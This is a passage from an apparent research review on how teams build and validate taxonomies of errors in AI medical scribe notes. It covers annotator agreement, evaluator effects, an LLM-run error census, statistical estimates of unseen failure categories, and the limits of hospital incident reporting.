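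Three annotators first applied a draft of the taxonomy to five traces, and kappa was 0.24. They then discussed every disagreement and rewrote the taxonomy, splitting, merging, adding and deleting failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. Kappa was then 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five, for an average of 0.88.

Because the traces were new, the annotators could not score well just by remembering what they had decided about the first five. Their agreement extended to material they had not discussed, and the improvement from 0.24 to around 0.9 is too large to put down to luck. Rare failure modes would tend to lower kappa, which makes the result more impressive.

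But the same three people wrote the codebook and did all the annotation. By the second round they had argued about what "failing to ask for clarification" meant and knew how each of them would treat a borderline case. Some of that understanding went into the written definitions, but some probably stayed in their heads, and kappa can't separate the effects of the two on their agreement. A better test would be to give the codebook to people who took no part in the discussions and measure how well they agree with each other and with the original three.

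Revising a taxonomy until the team developing it agrees can also change what it covers. The team can reach agreement about a difficult failure mode by defining it better, but also by merging it with a similar one or deleting it. A repeated step is easy to see, but judging whether a system should have asked a question requires a view about what a competent assistant would have done. A team that keeps only the categories it agrees on may lose important failures that are hard to judge. Readers could check for this if the team listed the categories it dropped and the reason for each.

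The sample is also small. Each annotator makes 70 yes-or-no judgements per round, covering 14 failure modes in each of five traces, and judgements about the same trace are related. If an annotator misreads how a task ended, several of the 14 answers for that trace may be wrong for the same reason. The drop from 0.92 to 0.84 could easily be noise, and so could part of the difference between MAST and the psychiatric study.

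### Disagreement as error and as information

Many studies treat disagreement as a mistake by one of the reviewers and resolve it. Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician decide, while the psychiatrists discussed their differences until they agreed. On this view, better training, clearer definitions, and tasks that make reviewers look at everything should reduce disagreement. Fox and colleagues note that expert evaluators disagreed so much about generated notes that the PriMock57 team, which had built a collection of mock consultations, proposed consultation checklists in 2022.

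The alternative is to treat some disagreements as reasonable differences between competent people and record them. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the right approach depends on the criterion. A note either kept the instruction to seek emergency care or it didn't, so a disagreement means somebody made an error. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and a single official answer would hide that.

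This distinction seems right, but many real cases fall between the two. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), a lead clinician rechecked two notes that human doctors had written and evaluators had marked. In one note, the lead clinician agreed that two statements were incorrect. One of them used the word "bilious", which the patient had never said, but the lead clinician thought the doctor might have written it out of habit. Whether that is an error depends on whether a note should record the patient's words or the doctor's usual shorthand. The lead clinician found no issues in the other note. If that verdict were final, any objection the evaluators had raised to the second note would be excluded from the count, although the lead clinician could also have missed something.

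Adjudicators can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by showing each reviewer the evidence the other relied on. A doctor who missed the penicillin reaction will almost certainly change their mind on seeing the line in the transcript. Two clinicians who disagree about restarting four drugs in a frail 80-year-old may both have read the whole record, and may still disagree after talking it over. Adjudicators should record whether a reviewer was persuaded or overruled. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the adjudication method in advance and keeping the original ratings, which makes it possible to record this.

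Recording disagreements can change the results considerably. In the Korean study, the psychiatrist judged the patient's words ambiguous in 303 of the 904 mismatches, about a third. If the researchers had treated the interviewing psychiatrist as always right, they would have counted all 303 as model errors. A fair report of the AI auditor's accuracy in the urology audit would give a separate figure for each urologist.

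For grades of harm, another remedy is to average several people's ratings. If a single rating has reliability *r*, and raters' errors are independent, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the 0.20 for the Copilot answers is the reliability of one expert, the average of all seven has a reliability of 0.64, and it would take 16 experts to reach 0.80. Few teams could have 16 experts review every output, but they might for the few that look most dangerous. Averaging makes sense when the experts are estimating the same thing and making random errors. If they assume different patients, and so half think an answer is harmless and half think it could be fatal, the average describes neither case, and it would be better to specify the patient and ask again.

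Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. For example, two clinicians who read the AI's draft before the transcript may overlook the same omission. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of the cases on which an AI judge and clinicians agree, and the same check would work for two human reviewers.

How much agreement a team needs also depends on what it is doing. While collecting failures for a taxonomy, it should keep any objection that the source supports, even if only one reviewer raised it. In the example with two doctors, requiring both to raise an objection independently would have removed eight of the ten flagged notes. To compare products or track a failure rate over time, the team needs categories that different people apply in the same way, because otherwise switching reviewers can make the scribe seem to have changed.

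## Whether another team would arrive at the same taxonomy

Most of the agreement figures so far come from reviewers who judged the same outputs with the same codebook. A second team starting from nothing would have to find the failures, group them into categories and count them, and could differ from the first team at each step.

### Finding the same failures

The best evidence on finding failures comes from usability research. Usability specialists look for features of a website or program that confuse its users, either by inspecting it themselves or by watching people try to use it. They record what is wrong, as clinicians do when reading a scribe's notes. Researchers have often given several specialists the same material.

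In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. Only 20% of these were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one.

Experienced professionals also report different problems. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 of them watch recordings of test sessions. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems that their group reported. For problems that at least one person rated critical or serious, the average was 50% for moderated sessions and 40% for unmoderated ones. When several people reported the same problem, one rated it critical and another minor in 24% of cases for moderated sessions and 30% for unmoderated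 ones.

Researchers call this the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* and found it among both novices and experts, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. They put agreement between evaluators at 5% to 65%, according to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* traces the idea to two 1998 papers, one by Jacobsen and colleagues and one by Rolf Molich, who later compared whole teams. In one comparison, 17 professional teams evaluated a New York hotel's website and reported 340 problems. Only nine problems were reported by more than half of the teams, while 205 were reported by a single team, including 61 that were serious or critical. However, some teams tested the site with users while others inspected it themselves, and their effort varied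 widely, so the result mixes differences in judgement with differences in procedure. The videotape study separates the two better because everyone watched the same sessions.

The effect should be smaller for clinical notes, because reviewers can check a note against a transcript but have no similar record for judging whether a menu is confusing. Two teams can also build the same taxonomy from different failures. For example, if they catch different omitted allergies, both will still create a category for omitted allergies.

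Suppose a team has a one-in-three chance of catching each failure in a set of notes. If the notes contain ten omitted allergies, the chance that the team catches at least one is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} = 98\%$$

If they contain only two, the chance is 56%. Two teams should therefore share most of the common categories even when their lists of failures barely overlap, but they will often differ on the rare ones.

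### A census that AI models carried out

Fox and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how categories and rates depend on method. They call their audit of three commercial scribes a census because they searched every note for failures. AI models found and verified the failures, and two clinicians checked samples, so the audit is not expert review in the usual sense. The researchers worked at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, but used none of its commercial products in the audit.

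Of the 142 consultations, 57 were British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and 40 were written by the researchers. The scribes produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note eleven times for a different known failure mode each time, such as a wrong dose, and a twelfth time for anything else.

This produced 13,678 suspected failures. The same model judged 7,780 of them unimportant, and nobody checked those. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of the other 5,898 after reading the full note and transcript. Both accepted 423 and both refuted 4,663. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled the remaining 812 and upheld 195, for a total of 618 verified failures.

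Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified failure. The 618 failures include repeats because several searches could report the same error. A model grouped failures that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors.

The two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked 33 of the 618 verified failures and rejected one. They also accepted all 13 candidates that the panel of models had rated important but refuted. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the panel let through few false alarms and rejected many real errors.

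The largest group, 111 failures, concerned allergies and medication. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. Another 93 failures were invented names or sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations that supposedly took place over the telephone.

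### Forming the same categories

Fox and colleagues fixed the upper levels of their taxonomy in advance. The top level used the four error types from Hose and colleagues' scheme, and the next had thirteen more specific categories. They formed the lowest level with software that groups similar descriptions, as Dai and colleagues had done with doctors' comments. In Fox and colleagues' study, the software formed 17 groups and left 55 failures unassigned.

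The software relies partly on random numbers, so the researchers ran it again with two other starting values, or seeds. These runs gave 20 and 21 groups. To compare the groupings, the researchers used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of failures that both runs put in the same group and corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{pairs together in both runs} - \text{pairs expected by chance}}{\text{maximum possible} - \text{pairs expected by chance}}$$

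Suppose one run sorts six failures into two groups of three, and a second run does the same except that it gives one failure a group of its own. The first run puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 4 together, all of which are also together in the first. There are 15 possible pairs, so chance would produce 6 × 4 / 15 = 1.6 matches. The index takes the average of 6 and 4 as the maximum, which gives

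$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 1.6}{5 - 1.6} = 0.71$$

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated groupings score about 0. The census runs averaged 0.727, so most of the boundaries stayed the same, while some groups split or exchanged members. But the runs differed only in their random numbers, whereas a second team would also have different failures, descriptions and software.

The settings mattered more than the seed. Across 24 combinations of settings, the software produced 17 to 54 groups, and the allergy and medication group stayed whole in only one combination. The researchers had decided beforehand that a good result would have 6 to 16 groups. No combination did, so they chose the closest, which had 17. That was reasonable, but it means the number 17 depends on the settings at least as much as on the scribes.

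The software also grouped failures mostly by clinical situation, such as diabetes test results, while the thirteen categories above them described failure modes. The researchers had planned to place a group under a category if at least 60% of its members already belonged to that category, but no group reached 60%, and the median was 30%. A language model therefore had to choose a category for each group. The model placed the allergy and medication group under omissions, although 20 of its 111 failures came from the search for invented content. In one of the group's cases, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

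People also disagree about grouping. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then decide, alone and in teams, which of the resulting problems were the same. Ten experts independently matched the problems too. The individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that the apparent size of the evaluator effect depends largely on how problems are matched.

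Comparing two taxonomies by their category names has the same difficulty, because someone must decide whether one team's "incomplete history" matches another's "omitted allergy". A fairer test would be to have both teams sort the same 100 failures with their own codebooks and calculate the adjusted Rand index, which doesn't require matching names because it depends only on which failures each team groups together.

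### A failure that fitted no category

The language model could not place one of the 17 groups under any of the 13 categories. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately corrected the plan, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded the thumb spica as the treatment given.

Fox and colleagues treat this as a new failure mode, in which a scribe takes a retracted statement as the final decision. They argue that the scribes didn't invent the splint, because the clinician had mentioned it, and that the error isn't a simple reversal of yes and no. All 11 findings came from this consultation and represent about two distinct errors, so they show that the failure can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

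This failure may or may not count as new, depending on the codebook. Under Draper and colleagues' definitions, it would be a factual inaccuracy because the note contradicts the audio. No person reviewed the model's decision that it fit no existing category, and another team could reasonably have grouped it with other contradictions. A separate category is still useful to a developer, who could test a scribe on consultations in which people correct themselves.

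A second team might not have seen the failure. If one consultation in 142 contains a correction like this, a new set of 142 has only a 63% chance of including one.

### Reporting the same rates

To measure the effect of the review standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidates from a sample of 115 notes again under a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, or when uncertain. The new one was to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

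| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with a failure | Omissions as a share of accepted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Claude Opus 5 accepted 902 candidates it had previously refuted and refuted none it had previously accepted.

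The two instructions are close to opposite extremes, so most pairs of teams would probably differ by less. The difference between the two models is more worrying. Given the same strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 found failures in 28% of notes and GPT-5.5 in 55%, so two teams could share a written standard and still report very different rates. When the two models disagreed, GPT-5.4 usually agreed with the harsher one, so using both did not produce a figure in between.

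The standard also changes which categories look common. The strict panel accepted 4.3% of suspected cases of text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%. Across the whole census, the panel accepted 32.2% of suspected wrong doses or measurements but 6.1% of suspected omissions. Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but the transcript doesn't show whether a detail was important enough to include.

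Omission counts can also depend on where a codebook requires a fact to appear. The researchers had GPT-5.5 examine 40 reported omissions that the panel had refuted, and it attributed ten of the refutations to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A codebook that requires allergies to appear in the allergy section would count an allergy recorded elsewhere as a failure, so two teams with different rules could report different omission rates for the same notes.

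Companies that make AI scribes have found similar effects. Fox and colleagues cite one company whose rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported. Another reported errors in 24.4% of notes when it used an automated reviewer and 6.2% when clinicians reviewed the notes unaided.

The failure rate also depends on the choice of consultations and products. Verified failures appeared in 43.4% of the scribes' notes on the British consultations, but in 18.3% of their notes on the scripts that the researchers had deliberately filled with traps. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation and had the lowest failure rate, 21.3%, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the others. Giving the three scribes equal weight would raise the overall rate from 31.3% to about 35%. Excluding invented identities and calendar dates, which access to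 patient records might have prevented, would lower the overall rate to 24.8%.

Hospitals have faced the same problem with trigger-tool reviews of patients' records. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies covering 194,470 admissions. The average was 30 harmful events per 100 admissions, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between 5.4 and 164.7 (the prediction interval). Patients' ages and the type of hospital explained part of the variation, so not all of it came from the reviewers.

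In a test in Sweden, five trained teams reviewed the same 50 admissions, so differences between patients could not explain differences in their results. The teams still found anywhere from 27.2 to 99.7 harmful events per 1,000 hospital days, and 69% of the events were each found by only one team.

Teams agree with their own earlier verdicts more often than with those of other teams. In the Norwegian study *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method*, teams reviewed the same records twice, and their two verdicts on whether any harm had occurred matched 84.9% of the time. A hospital that wants to know whether its scribe is improving should therefore keep the same reviewers and rules instead of comparing its rate with another hospital's.

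### Why audits disagree about omissions

Published scribe audits disagree most about omissions. Fox and colleagues compare their results with those of three earlier groups: Biro and colleagues; Anderson and colleagues, who tested five products; and Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a scribe.

| Audit | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% |
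| Biro and colleagues, first product | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, second product | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% |

Differences between products account for some of this. The same people reviewed both of Biro and colleagues' products under the same standard, and the shares still differed by 29 percentage points. In the census, too, one scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. This omission made up 53 of that scribe's 128 verified failures, and the other two scribes had no failures of this kind.

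The omission share also depends partly on the review standard. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model, the share rose from 22.3% to 33.9%.

But the review standard alone probably can't explain why the omission share of 23.1% is so far below those in the other audits. Only 31.1% of the candidates in the re-reviewed sample were omissions, so even a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have reported no more than that. The panel was stricter with omissions, but if it had accepted candidates from the omission search as often as those from the search for invented content, omissions would still have made up only about 44% of verified failures, below the lowest share in the other audits. The rest of the gap must come from the products and consultations, or from how each team looked for failures. Eleven of the census's twelve searches targeted particular failure modes, and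 only one of those targeted omissions, whereas a clinician comparing a note with a transcript may notice missing details first.

No audit has varied the products, the searches and the review standard separately, so nobody knows how much of the spread each one causes. To find out, two teams could each search the notes from the same two products, then each review both sets of candidates.

An error type's share of the total can also mislead, because it depends on how many other errors a scribe makes. In Biro and colleagues' study, the first product made about 55 omissions and 11 other errors, and the second made about 33 omissions and 28 other errors. Omissions would have been a smaller share of the second product's errors even if it had made as many omissions as the first.

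The share of notes with an omission does not have this problem. It was 15.4% in the census and 18% in the live pilot in which physicians checked their own notes for four types of error. The figures are close, but the methods differed so much that the match may be a coincidence.

### Estimating how many categories are missing

A team can estimate how much of its taxonomy is missing without waiting for a second team. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* (Chao, Chiu and colleagues, 2017) explains two formulas for this, one of which comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on German codes.

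Turing's formula, which the statistician I. J. Good later published, estimates the chance that the next failure will belong to a category nobody has seen. If the team has classified *n* failures and *f*₁ categories have appeared exactly once, then

$$P(\text{new category}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a team has classified 120 failures into 20 categories, 6 of which contain only one failure. The chance that the next failure needs a new category is about 6/120, or 5%. This is because, if the team had classified the same 120 failures in a random order, there would have been a 5% chance that the last one was the only example of its category and so needed a new one.

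The second formula, Chao1, estimates how many categories exist in total. It also uses *f*₂, the number of categories that have appeared exactly twice:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{n-1}{n} \times \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 20 + \frac{119}{120} \times \frac{36}{6} \approx 26$$

The formula follows from Turing's result. The unseen categories together account for about 5% of failures. Categories seen once have an estimated average frequency of 2*f*₂ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁), which is 6/714, or 0.84%. Unseen categories should be at least as rare as these, so there must be at least 5 / 0.84 of them, or about six.

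The estimate is a lower bound. It is close to the true total only if the unseen categories are about as rare as the ones that have appeared once. If many categories of failure each occur in only one note in 10,000, the team could be missing far more than six. The estimate is also imprecise. With Chao and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 21 to 53 categories.

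The formulas also assume that each failure is a random, independent draw, which is often untrue because failures cluster within notes. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes a version called Chao2 that avoids this assumption by counting the sampling units in which a category appears. For a scribe, the unit could be the consultation. The retracted splint looks like a well-established category because it produced 11 findings, but they all came from one consultation.

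Two of the census's 17 groups appeared in only one consultation and one appeared in two, so Chao2 gives an estimate of about 19 groups. Even this is too low, because the software could form a group only from ten or more findings, and it left 55 findings ungrouped. Applying Chao1 to the findings would have given a lower estimate of 17, with no groups missing, because no group could have appeared only once or twice in the findings.

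The codebook affects the estimate too. If the team in the example merged two of its six single-case categories, it would have 19 categories, with four seen once and four seen twice. The estimated total would fall from 26 to 21 even though the team had reviewed no new outputs. A team should therefore settle its definitions before using these formulas, and report the counts of categories seen once and twice so that others can recalculate the estimate.

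Qualitative researchers usually rely on saturation instead, meaning they stop collecting data when new material produces no new themes. This works well for understanding the main themes in a set of interviews, but less well for finding rare failures. If unseen categories account for 5% of failures, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 failures will include none of them, so a team that stops after 20 failures without a new category could easily stop too soon.

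Neither approach can count failures that the reviewers cannot see. For example, reviewers who have only a transcript cannot tell that a scribe misheard a word if the transcript contains the same mistake.

### When the products change

A team that repeated every step exactly might still be studying a different product, because companies update their scribes and may not tell users. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes. They collected most of their notes between 9 and 11 August 2026, but 121 came from a pilot in June, so the census may combine notes from different versions of the same scribe.

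The reviewers can also change. In the pilot, a panel of three earlier-generation models accepted 37.3% of candidates, compared with 10.5% in the final census. The census also used different searches and more notes, so the difference does not measure the effect of the newer models alone.

A team can separate changes in the reviewing from changes in the scribe by keeping its old notes and mixing some of them in with the new ones, without telling the reviewers which are which. Suppose the first review finds failures in 31% of notes, and a review a year later finds them in 20% of new notes. If the later reviewers find failures in 22% of the old notes, then 9 points of the 11-point drop come from the reviewing and 2 from the scribe.

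Categories are likely to last longer than rates. Fox and colleagues sorted the census failures into eleven broad types, and for nine of them, at least two scribes made that type of failure on the same consultation. Failures that recur across competing products are probably related to the task of writing notes, so an update to one product is unlikely to make the category obsolete. The missing diagnoses may be an exception, because they occurred with only one scribe, in both of its note templates, and a change of format might remove them.

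A team should keep a category after its count falls to zero, because the failure may only have become rare, and a later update could bring it back.

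## What incident reports and studies of work add

A reviewer comparing a note with its transcript can see that an AI scribe left out a penicillin allergy, but not whether the GP noticed or whether anyone later prescribed the drug. Incident reports and studies of people at work can provide some of this information. Hospitals have collected incident reports for decades, but most harmful events are never reported.

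### How an event becomes a report

Suppose the GP in the penicillin example signs the note that omits the allergy, a colleague prescribes amoxicillin two months later, and the patient develops a rash. Several things have to happen before this case appears in any statistics as an AI failure.

Someone has to notice that something went wrong. If the patient stops the tablets and doesn't call the practice, nobody there will find out.

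Whoever notices then has to decide to report it. Rashes are a known side effect of penicillins, so the colleague may see this one as bad luck and add the allergy to the record without reporting it.

If the colleague does fill in a form, they will probably write that a patient with a penicillin allergy received amoxicillin. They may not know that software drafted the earlier note, in which case they won't mention it.

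An analyst who wasn't there then has to categorize the incident, and based on that form, the sensible choice is a prescribing error. The report is accurate and the analyst made no mistake, but the classification leaves out the scribe's omission.

Many reports about medical devices contain too little information to show whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use machine learning. AI may have contributed to 108 of the events. Another 148 reports, about a third, did not include enough detail to tell. The devices were already known to contain AI, so the share of unclear reports would probably be higher for ordinary hospital incidents.

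### Under-reporting in hospitals

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, measured how much harm reporting systems miss. Investigators started with 302 harmful events that physicians had found in the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. They asked each hospital whether its reporting system had captured the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40 (14%), including only 2 of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death.

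Hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen most of the missing events as reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was an expected side effect. These events made up 62% of the total. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time. The administrators were guessing at their colleagues' reasons about two years later, but the pattern of reporting supports their explanation. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. A fall is sudden and visible, and hospitals train staff to report falls, while a catheter infection develops over days. A dropped allergy is more like the infection, because nothing happens at the moment of the error.

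Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients at three US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Of the 393 harmful events they counted, a trigger-tool review found 354, an automatic search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems found 4.

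The three counts add up to 393. Either no two methods found the same event, which seems unlikely, or the researchers credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may have reported a few more than four. Classen's earlier work also led to the trigger tool, and several co-authors worked at the institute that developed it. But reporting would still look poor even if staff had reported several times as many events.

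Both studies counted any harm from medical care, whether or not someone had made a mistake. Some of the unreported harms were therefore events that a reasonable nurse would not have called incidents. A scribe's errors are different, since an omitted allergy is a mistake even if nobody is hurt. But most of these errors cause no visible harm, which gives staff another reason not to report them.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest. The increase from 14% doesn't show that staff were reporting more, because the newer study also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds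 of surveillance. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients had flagged 40%.

Hospitals did not necessarily learn from the events they captured. They had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information. They should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, but reported only five. A national database would therefore contain even fewer events than the hospitals' own systems.

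### Reports have no denominator

The number of reports about a failure depends on four things:

$$R = N \times p \times d \times r$$

Here *N* is the number of outputs, *p* is the share that contain the failure, *d* is the chance that somebody notices it, and *r* is the chance that that person reports it in a recognisable form. If a hospital receives 12 reports of omitted allergies one quarter and 24 the next, the scribe may have become worse, or the hospital may have given it to twice as many doctors or run a training session on reporting. Ten of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed said their data were sometimes hard to interpret in this way.

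With a scribe, *N* is easy to find because the software logs every note, but the other quantities are harder. A hospital could estimate the product of *d* and *r* by copying the inspector general's method. Reviewers would find failures in a random sample of signed notes, then search the incident system for each one.

The estimate would be very rough, though. Suppose reviewers find 50 omitted allergies and the incident system has a report of only one. The capture rate is 2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11%. Each report could represent anywhere from nine omissions to about 2,000.

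Counts of device reports are also hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reported adverse events for 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe, hospitals may rarely use them, or nobody may have connected a problem with the device. A high count can mislead too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions. Many could be attributed to users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

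Incident reports are much better for discovering rare failures, because a failure that injures someone may well produce a report even if it occurs in only one note in 100,000. One good report is enough to justify a new codebook category. Reports also include details that a transcript lacks. The administrators said they valued staff accounts mainly for information about the patient, the circumstances and the steps that had failed.

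### Classifications built from reports

The best-known classification of computer problems in healthcare came from incident reports. In *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2010) searched 42,616 reports from one Australian state and found 99 relevant incidents, which described 117 problems. They derived categories from a quarter of the incidents, then had two people independently code the rest. The resulting 32 types of problem cover how information gets into a computer, moves between systems and comes out, along with general technical faults.

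Two years later, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification*, applied the scheme to the FDA's database of device reports and had to add four categories, including faults in software functions and in how a hospital had configured its system. Researchers have since used a version of the scheme on FDA reports about devices with machine learning. The share of problems that each study attributed to people's use of the technology varied enormously:

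| Reports | What the researchers classified | Machine or device | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health staff, 2003–2005 | 117 computer problems | 55% | 45% |
| FDA, 2008–2010 | 712 health IT problems | 96% | 4% |
| FDA, 2015–2021 | 266 events with machine-learning devices | 93% | 7% |

The difference between the first and second rows probably comes from who wrote the reports, not from computers becoming easier to use. Health staff write about what got in the way of their work, including confusing screens and wrong entries. Manufacturers, who must by law report malfunctions to the FDA, wrote 241 of the 266 reports about machine-learning devices. A taxonomy based only on manufacturers' reports would make it seem that how people use the devices hardly matters.

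The 266 events also provide little information about algorithms. In 82% of them, the problem was getting data into the device. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events, and many reports described mechanical faults, such as an arm that moved on its own. Algorithm errors were the main problem in 25 events (about 9%), and problems with how the device was used were the main problem in 18 (7%). With the mammography machine's events excluded, the share for problems with use could have been as high as 22%.

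Patients were harmed more often in events involving problems with use (10 of 18) than in those involving problems with the device (33 of 248). Reporting may explain part of the difference, because people will report a machine that breaks down even if nobody is hurt, but may only notice a mistake in using one after an injury.

Some of the use problems involved correct output, which an expert reviewer would not have marked as an error. Five people having heart attacks used a home heart monitor, which reported a normal rhythm. The device could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, during which the heart can keep a normal rhythm. One user delayed going to hospital because of the result. The manufacturer called these user errors, although a designer could reasonably ask why the result was so easy to read as "nothing is wrong".

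*A health IT-related classification system* (2020), from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, sets out the current version of Magrabi's scheme in full. This version has 24 categories in four groups: availability and infrastructure, use of the system, problems with the system, and transitions such as software updates. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2019 as the basis for a technical specification on reporting.

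In Magrabi's scheme, the penicillin omission would go under "wrong output/display error", as would an invented dose, a statement credited to the wrong person and nearly every other failure mode in a scribe taxonomy. The scheme is therefore too coarse to show what a scribe gets wrong. But it has categories for lack of training, interruptions, poor fit with the workflow and faulty updates, none of which a reviewer could see in a note. A hospital could use a scribe codebook to record the failure mode and Magrabi's scheme to record the circumstances.

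### How health services collect AI incidents now

Some American hospitals are adapting their existing incident forms to record problems that may involve AI. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two examples. MedStar Health lets staff indicate on a report that AI may have contributed to the incident. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag, along with an inbox for problems that don't affect safety. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports.

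Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, called the reporting field "a weak solution" because staff may blame a problem on something else. In the amoxicillin example, the colleague would have no reason to tick the box. Duke's reviewers might do better to check every medication incident for an AI-drafted note in the patient's history, which the hospital's software could show automatically. The flag would then not depend on what the reporter knew.

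In England, much of the public evidence comes from patients. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, began its research after people told local branches about errors in their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a commissioned poll of 4,039 adults and a separate set of 44 stories that people chose to send in. One patient, a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Another, who has a communication disability, found that notes on the NHS app did not match what they had meant to say.

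*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives further cases from Healthwatch. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null", leaving the patient believing they had the condition. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

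These patients' stories can't provide an error rate, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes. But unlike most other sources, the stories can show errors that doctors missed. Doctors' edits and comments show the errors they caught, while an error that a patient finds in a finished record is usually one the doctor overlooked. Patients were also at the appointment, so they can tell whether a drug listed in the record, such as Prozac, was mentioned.

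Patients are less able to find other kinds of error. They may not know that a dose is wrong, and many never read their notes. They may also not know that a scribe was used. Among the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know about a scribe can't report it as the cause of an error.

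A July 2026 commentary from the National Academy of Medicine, *Patient Safety in the Era of AI*, suggests relying less on people to notice and report problems. It proposes five draft conditions for safe care, including automatic, standardised measurement of safety with public reporting. A national system could then find patterns across hospitals. The commentary is mostly about using AI to make care safer and contains no data on incidents that AI has caused.

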